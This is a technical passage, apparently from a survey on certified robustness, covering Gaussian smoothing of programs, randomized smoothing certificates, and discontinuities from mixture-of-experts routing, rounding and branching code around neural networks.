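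We can't infer from the existence theorem how much of this gap training could close. By the theorem, for any trained network there is another that is about as accurate and on which intervals can prove nearly all of the first network's robustness. But an ordinary network has very little robustness on boxes of this size, so intervals could certify very little on the second network either. Training has to find a more robust function and also a network that computes it and whose robustness intervals can prove.

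These figures can't be compared directly with the Euclidean ones for LipNeXt. A box that allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255 has corners at Euclidean distance 1.74 from the image, about four times the largest radius reported for LipNeXt on that dataset.

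## Smoothing programs and smoothing classifiers

The step has no Lipschitz constant, and its interval bound has width 1 on every range around 0, so the methods described so far give no useful limit on its output near the jump. Another method replaces the step with a similar continuous function. Gaussian smoothing does this by averaging a function's outputs over random changes to its input, and it works on branching programs as well as networks. Programming-language researchers have used it to make programs easier to optimise, and researchers who study adversarial examples have used it to certify classifiers.

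### What averaging does to a function

Let Z be a list of independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed version of a function f is its expected output after we add Z to the input:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + Z)] = ∫ f(y) · N(y − x) dy,

where N is the probability density of Z. The integral is the convolution of f with a Gaussian, the operation that photo editors use to blur images. In the integral, x appears only inside N, which is a smooth function. The average therefore varies smoothly with x even where f jumps.

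For the step, f̂(x) is the probability that x + Z is at least 0. This equals Φ(x/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed step is 0.16 at x = −0.5, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.84 at x = 0.5. It is steepest at 0, where its slope is

1/(σ√(2π)),

or about 0.8 for σ = 0.5.

No smoothed function of one input with outputs between 0 and 1 can be steeper than this. Write Z as σz, so that z has standard deviation 1. Differentiating the integral gives

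f̂′(x) = (1/σ) · E[(f(x + σz) − ½) · z].

Subtracting ½ from f doesn't change the slope, because z is 0 on average. Since f − ½ lies between −½ and ½, the slope is at most ½ · E|z|/σ in size, and E|z| = √(2/π), which gives the stated limit. With several inputs, the same argument works along every direction, so this is a Lipschitz bound in the Euclidean norm. Salman and colleagues prove a similar bound in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), but theirs is twice as large because their proof doesn't subtract the ½.

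The smoothing bound is the same for a network of any depth. The product bound for ResNet50 was about 10^27 even before training, but after smoothing with σ = 0.5, the probability that it chooses a given class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8.

Smoothing doesn't limit the slope of every function. The smoothed version of x² is x² + σ², which has no Lipschitz constant over the whole line. Smoothing also changes functions that were already Lipschitz. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed clamp returns about 0.195 at x = 0, where the clamp returns 0. As σ shrinks, the smoothed function approaches the original at almost every input. The exceptions include jumps and single points where the function's value differs from its values nearby. The smoothed step is 0.5 at x = 0 for every σ, and the program "if x = 0 then 1 else 0" becomes the constant 0.

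### Executing a program on a distribution

In *Smooth Interpretation* (2010), Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama introduced Gaussian smoothing for programs as a way to automatically choose the numbers in control software, such as the temperatures at which a thermostat switches a heater on and off. They write a program that simulates the controller and returns an error, then search for the parameters that minimize it. A local search compares the error at nearby parameter values and moves towards the lower ones. But branches in the simulation often make the error flat over large regions, with sudden jumps between them. Within a flat region, nearby values all give the same error, so the comparison gives the search no direction to move in.

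Smoothing makes these flat regions slope. Suppose a search for a higher output of the step starts at x = −1. The step is flat there, but with σ = 0.5 the smoothed step has slope 0.108, rising towards the jump. With σ = 0.1 the slope is below 10^−20, too small to guide the search. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama therefore begin with a large σ, search, reduce σ and search again from the point just found.

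No algorithm can compute the exact average for every program. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama rejected random sampling because they knew of no way to ensure that the samples cover all the paths that matter. Their interpreter instead executes the program once on a whole probability distribution. It represents the distribution as a Gaussian mixture, a list of normal distributions with weights that add up to 1.

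The program "if x > 0 then skip else x := 0" computes the ReLU. With x = 0.5 and σ = 1, the interpreter starts with a single component of weight 1 and mean 0.5. The guard is true with probability 0.69, so a component with weight 0.69 enters the first branch and one with weight 0.31 enters the second. The second branch sets its component's mean to 0. After the branches join, the list contains both components, and the result is 0.69 · 0.5 + 0.31 · 0 = 0.345.

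Exact smoothing raises the ReLU's output at this input from 0.5 to 0.698, but the interpreter lowers it. The interpreter's answer is too low because it leaves the mean at 0.5 in the first branch, although the inputs that pass the test average about 1.01. For the step, whose branches return constants, the same procedure gives the exact value, Φ(x/σ).

Each branch can double the number of components, so the interpreter sets a maximum. When there are more components than that, the interpreter repeatedly merges the two whose merger changes the distribution least. It follows a loop until the weight of the runs still inside it falls below 10^−8.

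### A gearbox and a brake

One of the test programs simulates a car with five gears. Four parameters set the speeds at which it changes up, and the goal is to reach a target speed quickly. Each change takes 0.8 seconds, during which the car has no drive. The simulation covers 20 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the main loop runs 200 times. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama estimate that the program has roughly 2^200 paths or more, and the interpreter kept at most 80 components.

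The best speeds were 14, 24, 40 and 65. When all four parameters started at 40 or at 50, the search without smoothing got stuck on a flat region, while the smoothed search quickly found a good solution. But when they started at 30, the search without smoothing did better, because the error was already smooth near that starting point and smoothing had moved the minimum. These runs kept σ fixed, and reducing it gradually should correct such shifts.

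The second program controls a motorised wheel with a brake. The wheel starts at 2 radians and must be at π radians at a set time. The error is 0 if the final angle is within 0.00001 of π and 10 otherwise, so it is flat almost everywhere. With almost no smoothing, the search returned parameters that kept the brake on throughout while the wheel drifted. With σ = 0.01, it found parameters that turned the wheel steadily and applied the brake near the end.

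This program also showed that merging can bring jumps back. A tiny change in a parameter can alter which components the interpreter merges, which changes the result abruptly. With a limit of 30 components, the smoothed error had large jumps for some parameter values. Raising the limit to 150 almost eliminated them, but the analysis took longer.

### Soundness for a smoothed program

A year later, *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly* (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2011) set out conditions for an approximate interpreter, which now returns an interval for each output. The interpreter is sound if the interval always contains the exact smoothed value. It is robust if the interval's endpoints have derivatives of every order with respect to the inputs, and their first derivatives grow at most linearly with x and σ. A similar condition limits how fast the endpoints change with σ, because the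 search reduces σ in stages and the function being searched should not change completely between stages.

Their design first finds two simpler programs, one that never returns more than the original and one that never returns less. Each is a sum of linear functions restricted to boxes, and such functions have smoothed versions with exact formulas. Smoothing preserves the order of the three programs because an average of larger numbers is larger, so the two formulas bound the smoothed program from below and above. All merging takes place before x is chosen, so it can't cause jumps when x changes. The proofs of the two slope conditions require σ to stay above some positive constant. This is unavoidable because the slope of the smoothed step function at 0 grows without limit as σ approaches 0.

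A sound interval here is one that contains the smoothed program's output. At x = 0, a sound interval for the step function has to contain 0.5, which the step function never returns. The interval doesn't have to contain the original program's output, so it can't replace an interval bound on that output in a safety proof.

*Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama, 2014) uses smoothing to reach a proof about the original program. The method searches for parameters that make a program perform well and provably satisfy a specification with a required probability. The proof uses histograms that record how likely a variable is to fall in each of several ranges. Suppose the probability is 0.21 for the range from 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.02 for the range from 1.5 to 2.5. This is enough to prove that x > 0.5 has probability at least 0.23.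 If the threshold rises slightly above 0.5, the provable probability drops to 0.02, because the histogram doesn't show where in the first range x lies. Because of such jumps, the search uses smooth versions of the proof procedure. These are unsound, but they approach the sound procedure as the smoothing decreases, and in the limit the method finds parameters that provably meet the specification.

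### Slopes that account for both branches

Automatic differentiation extends backpropagation from networks to ordinary programs. For the step function, it returns 0 on both sides of the jump because it differentiates only the branch that runs. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) applies automatic differentiation to smooth interpretation. Each branch then has a weight given by a formula such as Φ(x/σ), whose slope shows how the output changes as the other branch becomes more likely.

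They identified four approximations in the original interpreter. It ignores dependence between variables, treats every result as normally distributed, leaves means and spreads unchanged at a branch, and limits the number of components. The third causes the error in the ReLU example. In larger programs, the limit on components had the greatest effect, and it sometimes made the computed slope jump or even have the wrong sign. For example, if one branch sets z to 0 and the other sets it to 1, merging the two gives a normal distribution centred on 0.5, and every later operation on z uses that distribution.

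Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger also built a method based on sampling. It runs the original program on randomly perturbed inputs, averages the slopes along the paths taken, and adds an estimate of the effect of switching branches. On a traffic simulation with four traffic lights, smooth interpretation gave the most accurate slopes of the methods they compared, but with 400 lights it made no substantial progress. With 1,600 lights, their sampling method clearly beat a simpler one that uses only the program's outputs, although the simpler one also did well in every experiment. Sampling was more reliable than smooth interpretation on these problems, although Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama had expected it to be "hopelessly inaccurate".

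Randone, Doz and colleagues (2026), in *DeGAS*, returned to calculating without samples, for programs that themselves draw random numbers. At a branch, DeGAS computes the mean and variance of the values that pass the test, so it gets the exact mean, 0.698, for the ReLU example. It also adds a little noise to constants, because a variable with no spread can make the result discontinuous in the parameters. With this noise, the test x ≥ 0 would fail half the time after the assignment x := 0, when it should always succeed, so DeGAS tests x > −δ instead. For noise of standard deviation 0.001, it uses δ = √0.001, about 0.032, or 32 standard deviations.

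Randone and colleagues prove that the result DeGAS computes is differentiable in the program's parameters. As the noise shrinks, this result converges to that of the same calculation without noise, which is itself an approximation of the program. On thirteen benchmark programs, DeGAS was broadly competitive with two standard sampling-based methods. It also succeeded on a small program that branches on a continuous random variable, where the other two did not converge. DeGAS can be slow on programs with many nested branches. One such benchmark took 318 seconds, compared with 58 and 3 seconds for the other methods. The language has no loops, so a simulation must have a fixed number of steps. In a thermostat simulation, DeGAS estimated switching temperatures of 16.78 and 19.97 degrees from data generated with 17 and 20.

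### Letting noisy copies vote

In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the final answer is the label with the most votes. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced certificates of this kind in 2019, using differential privacy. Noise that hides one patient's record can also hide a small change to an image. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius for Gaussian noise. If there are two classes and the winning class has probability p of being chosen for a noisy copy, no change of Euclidean length less than

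σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

Salman and colleagues derived this radius from a Lipschitz constant. Let f be 1 where the original classifier chooses the winning class and 0 elsewhere, so that f̂(x) = p. The slope of f̂ at x along any direction is E[f · z]/σ, where z is the noise in that direction divided by σ. For a given p, this slope is largest when f is 1 for the largest values of z and 0 for the rest. Since the average of f must equal p, the cutoff is z = −q, where q = Φ⁻¹(p). The average of f · z is then φ(q), where φ is the slope of Φ, so the slope of f̂ is at most φ(q)/σ.

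Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(q) at p. Multiplying the two slopes cancels φ(q), so Φ⁻¹(f̂(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. The answer stays the same as long as f̂ is above 0.5, or equivalently, Φ⁻¹(f̂) is above 0. Φ⁻¹(f̂) starts at Φ⁻¹(p) and falls by at most r/σ when the input moves by r, so it stays positive if r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p). This is the margin certificate again, with Φ⁻¹(f̂) as the score and 0 as the threshold.

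The step function shows that the radius can't be improved without knowing more than p. Its smoothed version is f̂(x) = Φ(x/σ), so Φ⁻¹(f̂(x)) = x/σ, a line with slope exactly 1/σ. At x = 1 with σ = 0.5, p = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, and the certified radius is 0.5 · 2 = 1, the exact distance to the jump. Applying the margin certificate to f̂ would give a radius of only (0.977 − 0.5)/0.8 ≈ 0.6.

With more than two classes, suppose the runner-up has probability p₂. Both Φ⁻¹(p) and Φ⁻¹(p₂) can move by r/σ, so the radius is

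(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If p = 0.8, p₂ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.53. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the same formula with a lower confidence limit in place of p and an upper one in place of p₂. It uses these limits because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a large network.

### What a finite number of votes can prove

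Suppose we run the step on 100,000 noisy copies of x = 1, again with σ = 0.5, and want 99.9% confidence. It returns 1 on about 97,700 of them. To allow for chance, we lower the estimate of p slightly, which reduces the certified radius from 1 to about 0.99.

At x = 5 the true radius is 5, and almost every copy returns 1. But even if all 100,000 copies return 1, this proves only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. Certifying a radius of 5 would take about 10^24 copies. Raising σ to 5 makes that radius easy to certify, because p is then only 0.84 and a modest sample can estimate it well. The step tolerates that much noise, but an image classifier would no longer recognise the picture.

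A statistical certificate can also be wrong. At 99.9% confidence, up to about one in a thousand certificates may be invalid on average, whereas a sound analysis never produces an invalid one. The certificate also describes an ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system can run only a limited number of noisy copies. If p is 0.51, a vote among 1,000 copies picks the wrong class about a quarter of the time, so the system should decline to answer when the vote is close.

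The main practical drawback of randomized smoothing is the computation. It needs 100,000 runs of the network per certificate, while a network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant needs one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids much of the sampling. It approximates the network by a linear function near the image and calculates how the noise affects the scores, much as smooth interpretation carries a normal distribution through a program. The paper reports certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary randomized smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. A sound certificate has to account for the error in the linear approximation.

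### Certified accuracy and the number of pixels

The same paper lists earlier results for CIFAR-10 photographs as the percentage of test images certified at each radius. The radius is measured in the sum norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values.

| Noise and certificate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace noise, Lecuyer and colleagues | 55.7 | 33.2 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
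| Laplace noise, Teng and colleagues | 60.4 | 38.8 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Uniform noise, Yang and colleagues | 69.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 29.2 |

All three rows use networks trained on noisy images. With ordinary training, every method certified between 7% and 13% at these radii, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The theorem applies to any classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier usually gives the right answer on noisy inputs.

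For the Euclidean norm, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The largest LipNeXt model certified 41.2% at the smaller radius of 0.14.

These results give only weak guarantees in the maximum norm. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so an equal change to all of them is √150,528, or about 388, times as large in the Euclidean norm as in the maximum norm. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees a radius of only 0.0013 in the maximum norm, about a third of a brightness step on a 255-step scale. This conversion is exact for a classifier that compares the image's average brightness with a threshold, because the smallest Euclidean change that alters its answer changes every value by the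 same amount.

Certifying changes of up to 8/255 in every value would require a Euclidean radius of 12.2. With 100,000 unanimous votes the radius is 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. Other noise distributions have the same problem. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a fixed radius in the maximum norm, the noise on almost every pixel has to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels.

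### Smoothing without a continuity proof

Randomized smoothing uses only the classifier's outputs, so it would work equally well on a branching program that returns yes or no. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the method for any function with two possible outputs and for many kinds of noise. It considers attackers who change some of the labels in the training data, so the function to smooth is a whole training procedure followed by a prediction, and the noise is random changes to the labels. Proving such a procedure continuous would be hopeless, and continuity would be meaningless for discrete labels. To be smoothed, a program must finish on every noisy input or have a time limit, and the noise must suit the kind of data it reads.

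Averaging numerical outputs can produce a result that makes no sense. Near the International Date Line, half the noisy positions might have longitude 179.9° and the other half −179.9°. Their average is 0°, on the other side of the world. Similarly, if a controller steers left or right to avoid an obstacle, averaging the two commands would steer straight into it. Voting avoids this because it always selects an answer that the program gave. But the selected answer still jumps where two answers are tied, and the certified radius there is 0.

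Rare paths also matter more for averages than for votes. Suppose a program returns 10^12 on a path taken with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. Its smoothed output is a million, but 99.9% of the time a thousand random runs will all miss that path, giving an estimate of 0. Smooth interpretation can find the path by analyzing the code. In a vote, a path this rare changes p by at most one in a million, which the confidence limit already accounts for.

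Both techniques leave the original function unchanged but use the smoothed one differently. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama discard it after the search and run the original program to compare the parameters they found. Randomized smoothing certifies only the smoothed classifier, so that is the one to deploy. The difference matters for the program that agrees with the clamp except on an interval one trillionth wide, where it returns 5. With σ = 0.5, that spike changes the smoothed output by less than 10^−11, so it barely affects a bound on the smoothed program, but the original program still returns 5 on any input in that interval.

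## Discontinuous operations inside neural systems

A system built around a neural network usually chooses something, such as a label, a word or a branch of code, by comparing numbers that the network computes. Even if those numbers vary continuously with the input, the choice can jump at the guard boundary, where the outcome of the comparison changes. A Lipschitz bound for the network limits only how much the numbers can change when the input changes, so the verifier needs a separate argument for the choice.

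### Choosing a label

Classifiers usually end with argmax, which returns the position of the largest number in a list. If the scores are 4.001, 4 and 1, lowering the first by 0.002 changes the answer from the first class to the second.

A classifier that assigns more than one label within a connected region of inputs must be discontinuous somewhere in that region, because labels are discrete and a continuous function from a connected region to a discrete set is constant. Robustness guarantees therefore rely on the margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, and can't cover an input where those scores tie. A classifier can also decline to answer when the margin is small. A tiny change in the input then never switches the output directly from one class to another, although it can still change an answer to no answer.

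### Routing between experts

Some networks also have selection steps in their middle layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert, and the layer runs only the k highest-scoring experts and sums their weighted outputs. Many large language models use such layers because they add parameters with little extra computation per token.

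Suppose k = 1 and two experts output 0 and 10 near some input. The softmax function turns their scores into weights, which are both 0.5 at a tie. The layer returns 0.5 · 0 = 0 just before the tie, when the first expert scores higher, and 0.5 · 10 = 5 just after it, when the second does. A layer that ran both experts would return 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 10 = 5 at the tie and stay near 5 on either side. Some models rescale the selected weights to add up to 1. A single selected expert then always has weight 1, and the jump grows to 10.

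When two experts tie for the last selected place with weight w, the layer's output jumps by w times the distance between their outputs. The layer is continuous there only if both experts give the same output, which its design does not enforce. Chaudhuri and colleagues check the same condition for the branches of a program.

A verifier can instead prove that the selection stays the same throughout a region. Let γ be the gap between the k-th and the next highest score. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves that the same experts win if every score moves by less than γ/2, since no selected score can then fall to the level of an unselected one. For a linear router, the exact distance from the layer's input to the nearest tie is the smallest value of

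(zᵢ − zⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

over all selected experts i and unselected experts j, where z is an expert's score and w its list of router weights. Within that distance, the same experts run, and the methods for local Lipschitz constants apply.

The verifier has to repeat this argument for every token at every such layer. A 1,000-token text in a model with 48 of these layers involves 48,000 selections, so some of the gaps will probably be tiny. Some implementations also limit how many tokens an expert accepts, so other tokens can affect which experts run even if no score has changed.

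Most inputs near a boundary are near a tie between just two experts. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that within a large ball of radius R, the share of inputs within ε of a two-way tie scales as ε/R, and the share near a three-way tie as (ε/R)². They also prove that an input drifting at random will eventually cross a boundary. In a small image classifier with 32 experts per layer, they picked an input near a large jump and moved it across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps, and the change in the output did not shrink to 0.

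### How much the jumps matter in practice

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, found no sign that these jumps help an attacker in image classifiers. They compared an ordinary vision transformer with a version in which every second feedforward layer had 32 experts, two of them active per token. The version with experts had a lower error on unaltered ImageNet photographs, 17.8% against 19.3%, and its error stayed lower over a wide range of attack sizes.

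The attacks did change the routing. On a scale from 0 (the same experts) to 1 (none in common), the stronger attack reached about 0.5 in one layer. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts on opposite sides of a tie usually give similar outputs. That is plausible, but the attacks follow gradients, which don't reflect the jump at a tie, so the attacks may have missed input changes that exploit the jump. A proof would still have to bound the difference between the experts' outputs at each boundary.

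Rounding errors can also change which experts the router selects. This causes trouble in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another computes the training update from them. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the example of a token sent to experts 2 and 7 in the first program and to 2 and 8 in the second. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording the selection during generation and reusing it in training, so that both programs use the same experts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this as the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping such training stable. Training also changes the router's scores directly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, one update replaced roughly 10% of the active experts for the same text, according to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025).

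Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, estimated how much harm such switches do. Gu simulated storing a language model's memory of earlier tokens in a 4-bit format, which slightly alters the router's inputs. Forcing the model to use its original experts removed about 31% of the resulting increase in prediction error (95% interval 20% to 41%), and a repeat run gave 23%. A small gap between scores predicted fairly well that the experts would switch, but it predicted no better than chance whether the switch would do harm. Gu describes the study as a pilot, and its main results come from one model with about seven billion parameters.

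### Continuous routing

Running every expert and mixing the outputs removes the jump, but it also removes the saving in computation. The mixture can still be steep. When two experts have equal weights, the router adds a slope equal to a quarter of the difference between their outputs, multiplied by the rate at which the gap between their scores changes. For outputs of 0 and 10, that slope is 2.5 times the rate. Multiplying the router's weights by 100 makes the slope at the tie 100 times steeper, so the mixture comes close to jumping from 0 to 10.

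Puigcerver and colleagues argue that very large inputs don't make this slope grow, because one expert then usually gets nearly all the weight. But an input can also grow while the experts' scores stay equal. Suppose two experts return y and −y, and their scores are x and 0. At x = 0 both weights are 0.5, and the slope in x is y/2, which grows without limit as y does. Like self-attention, such a mixture may have only local Lipschitz constants.

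Soft MoE, another continuous design, sends each expert weighted averages of all the tokens. This lets later tokens influence the results for earlier ones, so it doesn't suit models that generate text one token at a time. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) uses a ReLU to compute each expert's weight. In the paper's example, softmax weights change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). Top-1 routing turns these into (0.51, 0) and (0, 0.51), so with experts that output 0 and 10, the layer's output jumps from 0 to 5.1. With a ReLU, an expert switches on or off only where its weight is 0. A typical switch from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) changes the output from 0 to 0.1.

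The number of active experts in ReMoE varies from token to token, and a penalty during training keeps the average near a target. Continuous routing did not reduce accuracy in the reported tests. With eight experts, ReMoE averaged 40.0% accuracy on seven language tasks, compared with 39.7% for top-k routing.

Tran Huu and colleagues change top-k routing only near ties. Their layer also runs any expert whose score is within ε of the k-th highest, with a weight that fades to 0 as the gap reaches ε. Suppose k = 1, ε = 0.2, the fading is linear, and the expert that outputs 0 leads by 0.1. The other expert then gets half its softmax weight, and after the weights are rescaled the output is about 3.1. As the lead goes from 0.2 through 0 to −0.2, the output rises continuously from 0 through 5 to 10. With a smaller ε, the layer runs fewer extra experts, but the output rises more steeply.

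On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the smoothed model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.35, compared with 35.52 for ordinary top-2 routing. The smoothed model used 2.5 experts per token on average, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. A version that phased out the smoothing during training reached 34.62 with two experts, but its output again jumps at every tie. On text altered by an attack, smoothing lowered perplexity by about 3%, the same proportion as on clean text, so this test doesn't show that continuity itself made the model more robust.

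### Signs, rounding and hard attention

Some networks use the sign function in place of the ReLU. It returns 1 if its input is at least 0 and −1 otherwise, so it jumps by 2 at 0 and each result fits in one bit. A verifier can bound each neuron's input over a region to find which signs can flip there. If the next layer averages 100 signs and only three can flip, the average changes by at most 3 · 2/100 = 0.06. Checking the eight combinations of those three signs separately gives a more precise answer. If every activation is a sign function, the layers after the first take only bits as input, so a solver for Boolean formulas can analyse them.

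Rounding to a grid of spacing s has jumps of size s, but it moves any number within the grid's range by at most s/2. If the later layers have Lipschitz bound L in the maximum norm, removing the rounding changes the output by at most L · s/2. With L = 10 and s = 0.01, this bound is 0.05. A verifier can therefore analyse the network without rounding and add an error term of this form for each rounded layer. This doesn't work for the sign function, because the difference between x and its sign can be arbitrarily large.

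Hard attention copies the value of the highest-scoring token, whereas ordinary attention averages all the values. If two tokens with values 0 and 10 tie for the highest score, a tiny change in either score can make the output jump by 10. As with mixture-of-experts routing, a verifier can prove that every score changes by less than half the gap between the top two, or show that the tied tokens have nearly equal values.

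### Overlapping boxes in object detectors

An object detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for the same object, each with a score. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

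Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two boxes of equal height span 0 to 10 and x to x + 10. Their overlap is (10 − x)/(10 + x), which equals 0.5 at x = 10/3. Moving the second box from 3.33 to 3.34 therefore changes the number of detected objects from one to two. The extra box may delete a third one, so one small shift can change several results. The surviving box can also change where two scores tie.

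A verifier can prove that the output stays the same by showing that no comparison of scores or overlaps changes its result, but a hundred boxes give 4,950 pairs to check. A weaker property is often enough. Whatever the order of the scores, suppression deletes a box only if it keeps another that scores at least as high and overlaps it by more than the threshold. If the verifier proves that the network always proposes a high-scoring box around a pedestrian, the final output must contain that box or one that overlaps it by more than half. This holds even when the list of boxes changes discontinuously.

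### One changed token and everything after it

A language model computes a score for every possible next token. Greedy decoding appends the highest-scoring token to the text, and the model computes the next scores from the longer text. When the top two scores are nearly equal, a small change in them can switch which token is appended and so change the rest of the answer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, showed that rounding alone can change which word a language model chooses. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. The order depends on the hardware and on how many questions the system processes at once (the batch size). They ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one case, a model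 gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the two runs chose different words.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, gave differing answers to over 90% of a set of mathematics problems when it used a common 16-bit format, and to 2.2% when it used a 32-bit format. On a harder test with only 30 problems, its accuracy in the 16-bit format had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The standard deviation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers, was 1.7 points.

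Longer answers are more likely to diverge because each token is another chance for a flip. If each token independently had a one in 10,000 chance of flipping, about 5% of 500-token answers would change, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. In the experiments, the reasoning models' two leading tokens were also often very close.

A verifier can rule out a change in the top-scoring option if rounding moves each score by less than half the gap between the top two, but this bound has to hold at every step. More precise arithmetic makes the bound easier to meet. Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in 16 bits and computed in 32. This kept the share of differing answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than a fully 32-bit system.

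Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities is an alternative that makes the distribution of texts vary continuously with the scores, because the probability of any particular text is a product of probabilities that do. But if rounding shifts the probability of any event by at most δ at each step, these shifts can add up to as much as n · δ for an event involving n tokens.

### What counts as a small change to a text

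Text is discrete, so every function of a text is trivially continuous, as is every program that takes only integers as input. A claim that a text model is robust is meaningful only relative to a chosen distance between texts.

One way to measure the distance between two sentences is to count the words that differ. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each has five acceptable synonyms. Replacing at most two words gives 4,851 sentences, including the original, and a verifier can test them all. Replacing any number of words gives 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to test individually. The verifier then needs bounds that cover many sentences at once, such as an interval for each word that contains the vectors representing its synonyms.

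Those vectors, called embeddings, also provide a distance. The network is an ordinary function of them, so Lipschitz bounds and interval bounds apply. But a certificate in this distance may cover no other text. If the certified radius is 0.3 and the nearest other word's vector is 0.8 away, the certificate doesn't cover replacing that word. Measuring distance by counting edits has a different weakness, because inserting "not" is one edit but can reverse a sentence's meaning. A system that never changed its answer after one edit would get many such sentences wrong.

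### Networks inside ordinary code

Often a network's output goes to ordinary code, which can jump at any guard. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, use this example, where x lies between −5 and 5 and NN is a network:

y := NN(x); if y ≤ 1 then z := x + 10 else z := x − 5

The program must end with z ≤ 1. At y = 1 the two branches differ by 15, so the conditional rule can't prove the program continuous, however small the network's Lipschitz constant is.

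The verifier can check each branch separately. The first gives z between 5 and 15, which always violates the requirement, and the second gives z between −10 and 0, which always satisfies it. The program is therefore safe exactly when the first branch never runs. If interval bounds on the network show that y stays above 1 for every allowed x, the verifier has proved the program safe without reasoning about the jump.

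An engineer could also replace the jump by blending the two formulas as y goes from 0.9 to 1.1. This would make the program continuous, with a slope of up to 15/0.2 = 75 in y. Halfway through the blend, z equals x + 2.5, which is still unsafe for most values of x, so continuity alone would not meet the requirement. The engineer would also have to deploy the blended program, as with a smoothed classifier.

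The same options exist for larger systems. A retrieval step finds the stored documents whose vectors are closest to a query's and passes them to a language model. A small change to the query can bring in a different document, and no Lipschitz bound limits how different it is. A verifier can use the gap in distance between the last document selected and the next closest to prove that the selection stays the same, or it can check the later steps for every document that might be selected.

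When a language model calls a tool, a check in the code can be easier to verify than the model. Suppose the model may issue refunds, and the code rejects any amount above 100. We can then prove that no single refund exceeds 100 by analyzing only the code, and the proof holds for any text the model might produce. Similarly, applying the clamp to a network's output guarantees a number between 0 and 1. These guards limit the output, but they can't ensure that a permitted refund is the right one.

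Yang and Chaudhuri address the harder problem of training a network so that the surrounding program becomes safe. Ordinary gradients don't help in the example, because neither branch's formula depends on y. Their method, differentiable symbolic execution, carries intervals through the program and samples one branch at each guard, with probability equal to the share of the interval that satisfies that branch's condition. If y lies between −2 and 2, the first branch has probability 3/4. Suppose the loss is the largest amount by which z can exceed 1, which is 14 in the first branch and 0 in the second. The expected loss is then 0.75 · 14 = 10.5. Shifting the range of y to between −1 and 3 lowers the probability to 1/2 and the expected loss to 7, so minimizing the expected loss pushes y upward.

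Like smooth interpretation, Yang and Chaudhuri's method weights branches by probability, but it smooths only the training loss, so the trained program remains discontinuous. Because sampling can miss an unsafe path, they check the trained program with a separate, sound interval analysis that splits the inputs into at least 10,000 boxes.

The tests covered a thermostat, two vehicles on a racetrack, an aircraft avoiding a collision and a cart balancing a pole. Even with 200 training examples, the analysis proved about 80% of the paths safe, but the other 20% had no proof, so the programs were not fully verified. A method that merges the intervals from both branches failed to produce safe programs on three of the four tasks. The networks in the first three tasks had fewer than 9,000 parameters each, and training on the racetrack task took about 13 hours.

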